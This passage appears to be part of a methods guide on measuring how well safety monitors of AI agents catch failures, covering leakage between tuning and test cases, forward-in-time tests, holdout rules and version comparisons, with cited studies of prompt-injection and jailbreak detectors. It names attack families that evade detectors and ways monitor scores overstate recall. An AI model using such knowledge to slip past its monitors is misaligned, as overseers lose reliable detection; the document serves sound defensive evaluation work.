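Incidents often come in near-identical groups, because an agent repeats a mistake in a loop or several customers report the same fault. If a team splits its cases randomly into two halves, a group of five near-duplicates will be divided between them about 94% of the time, and developers will then tune the monitor on some of the duplicates and test it on the others.

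Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, measured how misleading a random split can be. Akhi trained a classifier to detect prompt injections, which are texts that try to override an application's instructions. The classifier scored 100% on a random split, but 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. When Akhi kept three types of attack out of training (disguised text, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages), accuracy fell to 75.5%. Calling every prompt malicious would have scored 66% on that test.

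Adding 24 examples of disguised and split attacks to the training data raised accuracy on a related test from 66.7% to 96.5%. So once developers tune on even a few examples from a family, that family no longer tests whether a monitor can catch unfamiliar failures.

A case's source can also reveal its label. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. For one model, AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when Fomin left the tested dataset out of training. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could do well by recognising a dataset's style. A monitor could likewise do well by recognising where a case came from if all its planted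 failures came from one template and all its harmless cases came from ordinary traffic.

Harmless cases need source labels for a similar reason. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) kept all variants of a prompt on the same side of its split. One detector did almost perfectly on the ordinary test but flagged about a third of the harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. Training on more difficult harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts built in the same way, but the detector still flagged many of the public prompts.

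To test a monitor on an unfamiliar family, the team removes that family's cases from the tuning data, along with any instructions that came from them. It then rebuilds the monitor, sets the threshold without using the family, and measures recall on the family at a fixed false positive rate. Feng and colleagues had a language model check samples of their training data for the property they meant to leave out, and a team could check its incidents the same way. If people write the monitor's instructions by hand, someone who has not read the family's incidents should rewrite them. Rebuilding the monitor for every family would take a lot of work, but a team could pick one family at random each quarter.

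This test doesn't work for a classifier whose training data the team can't inspect. One published classifier caught all 300 disguised attacks in Akhi's test, while Akhi's own classifier caught 18%, but the published one may have been trained on similar attacks.

### Testing forward in time

To run a forward test, the team freezes a version of the monitor, including its instructions and threshold, and records the date. The team then waits for other channels to find new failures and runs the frozen version on them. A failure that the monitor also flagged counts only if another channel found it independently, because the monitor would score close to 100% on failures that only it had found.

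If staff, customers and auditors find 24 failures in three months and the frozen version flags 15, its recall on those failures is 63%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 81%. Adaptive overfitting can't have affected this result, because none of the failures had happened when the developers finished their work. The result also reflects any change in the failures since then. But it still depends on what people notice, so it will overstate recall if they mostly report blatant failures.

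As soon as the team has tested the frozen version on these cases, it can give them to its developers. A severe incident can therefore count in the forward test even though developers have to read it the same day.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) ran a forward test on ten months of jailbreaks and harmless requests. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They also retrained a detector every week on its own verdicts and tested each version on the following week's data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, weekly retraining reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%.

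The weekly results are less reassuring about new kinds of attack, because much of each week's test repeated templates from earlier weeks. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 templates, which Piet and colleagues sampled according to their popularity at the time. They expected self-training to fail on a completely new technique. A separate method, which tested whether a suspicious prompt could unlock other harmful requests, found some attacks that the retrained detector had missed. A monitoring team should report results separately for families that first appeared after the freeze.

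A team with dated records can also simulate a forward test on old data, as malware researchers do. *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (2026), which covers attacks on industrial systems, applies the date rule to thresholds as well as training data. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) extends the rule to labels. Activity from the training period that was found to be malicious only later stays in the training data, because removing it would use knowledge from the future. A monitor built on a recent language model may still use such knowledge, since the model's training data could include accounts of the old incidents.

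### Rules for the holdout

Forward tests are slow, and a team has to decide whether to release an update before it has any results from one. The holdout gives an earlier answer, but only if the team controls access to it. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, describe software that does this for machine learning models. One group supplies the test cases and another develops the models. The software counts how often the developers use the test and requests new cases when they reach a fixed limit. Adapted to a monitor, the rules could be:

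1. Someone who does not develop the monitor keeps the holdout and runs every test. Developers see neither the cases nor the verdicts on individual cases.
2. The team sets the pass mark and the number of tests in advance. Informal runs count.
3. The keeper sends the scores to whoever approves releases. Developers learn only whether the version passed, if that.
4. A case moves to the regression suite when a developer reads it. When the allowed number of tests runs out, all the cases move and the keeper starts a new holdout.
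5. If the team replaces cases earlier, it chooses them by age or by lot, never by result.

Moving cases out of the holdout set based on their results would reintroduce selection bias. Suppose version 2 catches 195 of 300 holdout cases, or 65%, and the team moves 100 of the caught cases to the regression suite because they have become easy. The same version would then score 95 out of 200, or 47.5%. Anthropic's advice to graduate mastered tasks is meant to keep a test difficult, not to estimate a catch rate.

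With one update a month, the team would run 12 tests a year on a holdout of 300 planted failures. The table shows how far any of the 12 scores might be from the monitor's true recall on failures of the same kind, with 95% confidence across the year. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality and counts every version the developers might have written in response to the results, as Renggli and colleagues do for pass-or-fail answers.

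| What developers learn each month | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| Pass or fail, with a new holdout after the first fail | 10 |
| Pass or fail all year | 14 |
| The exact score | 33 |

The second row is the best arrangement for a monitor that normally passes. As with Nakkiran and Błasiok's holdout, a run of identical answers provides no information, so the margin is the same as in the first row. A pass mark of 55% would suit a monitor with a recall of about 65%, because it would rarely fail by chance, but the holdout would then detect only large drops in recall.

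These are worst-case margins, and ordinary developers would probably do less damage than the last row allows. The margins are also correct only if the cases are independent. If 60 people each wrote five cases, and the monitor's results on two cases by the same author had a correlation of 0.1, the 10-point margin would grow to about 12 points.

More elaborate protection is rarely worthwhile for a 300-case suite. Dwork and colleagues' theorem for Thresholdout would require about a million cases for these 12 tests, even with a budget of one. In FDA simulations, repeatedly retraining models after testing them on the same small dataset inflated the scores. Thresholdout reduced the inflation but made the scores less certain, and a 300-case score is already uncertain.

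Renggli and colleagues considered 30,000 to 60,000 labels for every 32 tests reasonable for many users, but they assumed each label takes two seconds. If judging a transcript takes five minutes, 30,000 labels would take one person more than a year. Formal limits become more useful when an AI agent tries hundreds of versions automatically and the team can produce thousands of planted failures. When people make a dozen updates, it is enough to hide the cases, count the tests and replace the holdout on schedule.

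### Comparing an old and a new version

To compare two versions on real traffic, the team runs both on the same transcripts and pools everything that either one flags. In the running example, version 1 flagged 10,000 of 10 million transcripts. Suppose version 2 also flags 10,000, including 6,000 that version 1 flagged.

| | Transcripts | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions flag | 6,000 | 57 |
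| Only version 1 flags | 4,000 | 3 |
| Only version 2 flags | 4,000 | 8 |
| Neither flags | 9,986,000 | 32 |

Reviewers need to read only the 8,000 transcripts on which the two versions disagree, because the transcripts that both flag can't affect which version catches more failures. Renggli and colleagues use the same shortcut. When two models disagree on 10% of cases, 2,188 labels are enough to measure the difference in their accuracy to within one percentage point.

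Version 2 catches eight failures that version 1 misses and misses three that version 1 catches, but this is weak evidence that it is better. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The evidence for the rival is much stronger. It catches 27 failures that version 1 misses and misses 12 that version 1 catches, and a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if it were no better or worse than version 1. Reading 8,000 disagreements at five minutes per transcript would take one person about four months, so a team may have to read a random share of them and accept more uncertainty.

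The team should also read a sample of transcripts that neither version flagged. These transcripts can't change the ranking, but without them the team learns nothing about the failures that both versions missed. A weighted audit is more likely to find such failures. As in any audit, reviewers should not see either version's verdicts.

A comparison is fair only if both versions have a similar false positive rate. That rate can change even when the monitor stays the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), Shire and Kim took monitors that read a language model's internal activity, set each to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then updated the language model but not the monitor. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1% to 15%, although AUC barely changed in any of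 these tests.

After the update, that monitor might appear to have better recall when it had only become more sensitive to everything. Shire and Kim found that resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the false positive rate to its target without new labels. A team using such a monitor should reset the threshold after every update to the AI system it watches, and record the new threshold as a new version.

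Pairing the verdicts also makes the holdout more informative. Suppose that, on 300 cases, a new version catches 20 that the old one missed and misses 10 that the old one caught. Its recall is 3.3 points higher, and the 95% confidence interval for that one comparison runs from 0.2 points worse to 6.9 points better. The new version would pass a rule allowing it to be at most two points worse, but the result doesn't establish whether it is better. Renggli and colleagues allow an "unknown" outcome for this situation and require the user to decide in advance whether it counts as a pass. For a safety monitor, the old version should normally stay in place when the result is unknown.

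### Reporting the results

A single score can't represent all of this, so a report needs several lines. The table shows what version 2's report might contain three months after release.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval or comment |
|---|---|---|
| Retention of version 1's catches | 57 of 60 (95%) | 86–98%; three lost cases attached |
| Known misses now caught | 3 of 15 | Not an estimate of recall |
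| Recall on planted failures | 195 of 300 (65%) | 55–75%, allowing for 12 tests |
| Recall on failures that other channels found since release | 15 of 24 (63%) | 41–81% |
| Recall on a family left out of tuning | 9 of 30 (30%) | 15–49% |
| Ordinary transcripts flagged | 0.1% | Threshold last re-set on 1 June |
| Coverage | 80% of transcripts | None from tests run by contractors |
| Holdout use | 4 of 12 tests | Developers saw pass or fail only |

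On the day of release, the line for failures found by other channels would be empty, so the report should show the previous version's result, labelled as such, until there are enough new cases. The intervals account only for chance in which cases the team collected. The report should therefore also state in words that planted failures may be easier to detect than real ones and that staff may notice only blatant failures.

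The team should multiply recall by coverage, which lowers 65% recall to 52% if failures are as common in the transcripts the monitor doesn't read as in those it does. The team should not average the recall lines.

### A version for small teams

The obvious objection is that only a large company could afford all this. A small team can't read thousands of disagreements, and its monitor may have a single developer. But much of the benefit comes from steps that take little time:

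- Log every failure that anyone reports, with the date and whether the monitor flagged it.
- Call the score on past catches "retention", and never quote it as recall.
- Before each major release, freeze the new version and write down the date.
- Ask someone who has not seen the monitor to write 50 failures, and test on them twice a year.

Writing the 50 failures would take one person less than two weeks at an hour per case. If the monitor caught 35 of them, its recall on such failures could be from 55% to 82%. That range is wide, but all of it is below 95%, so a 95% score on past catches would overstate the monitor's recall on failures of this kind.

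A developer working alone can't keep a holdout set secret from themselves, but they can run a forward test by freezing the monitor and checking it against failures that happen later, which nobody could have tuned it to catch. If customers report ten failures over the next six months and the frozen version flagged only four of them, the developer has six real misses to study and good reason to doubt a high suite score.
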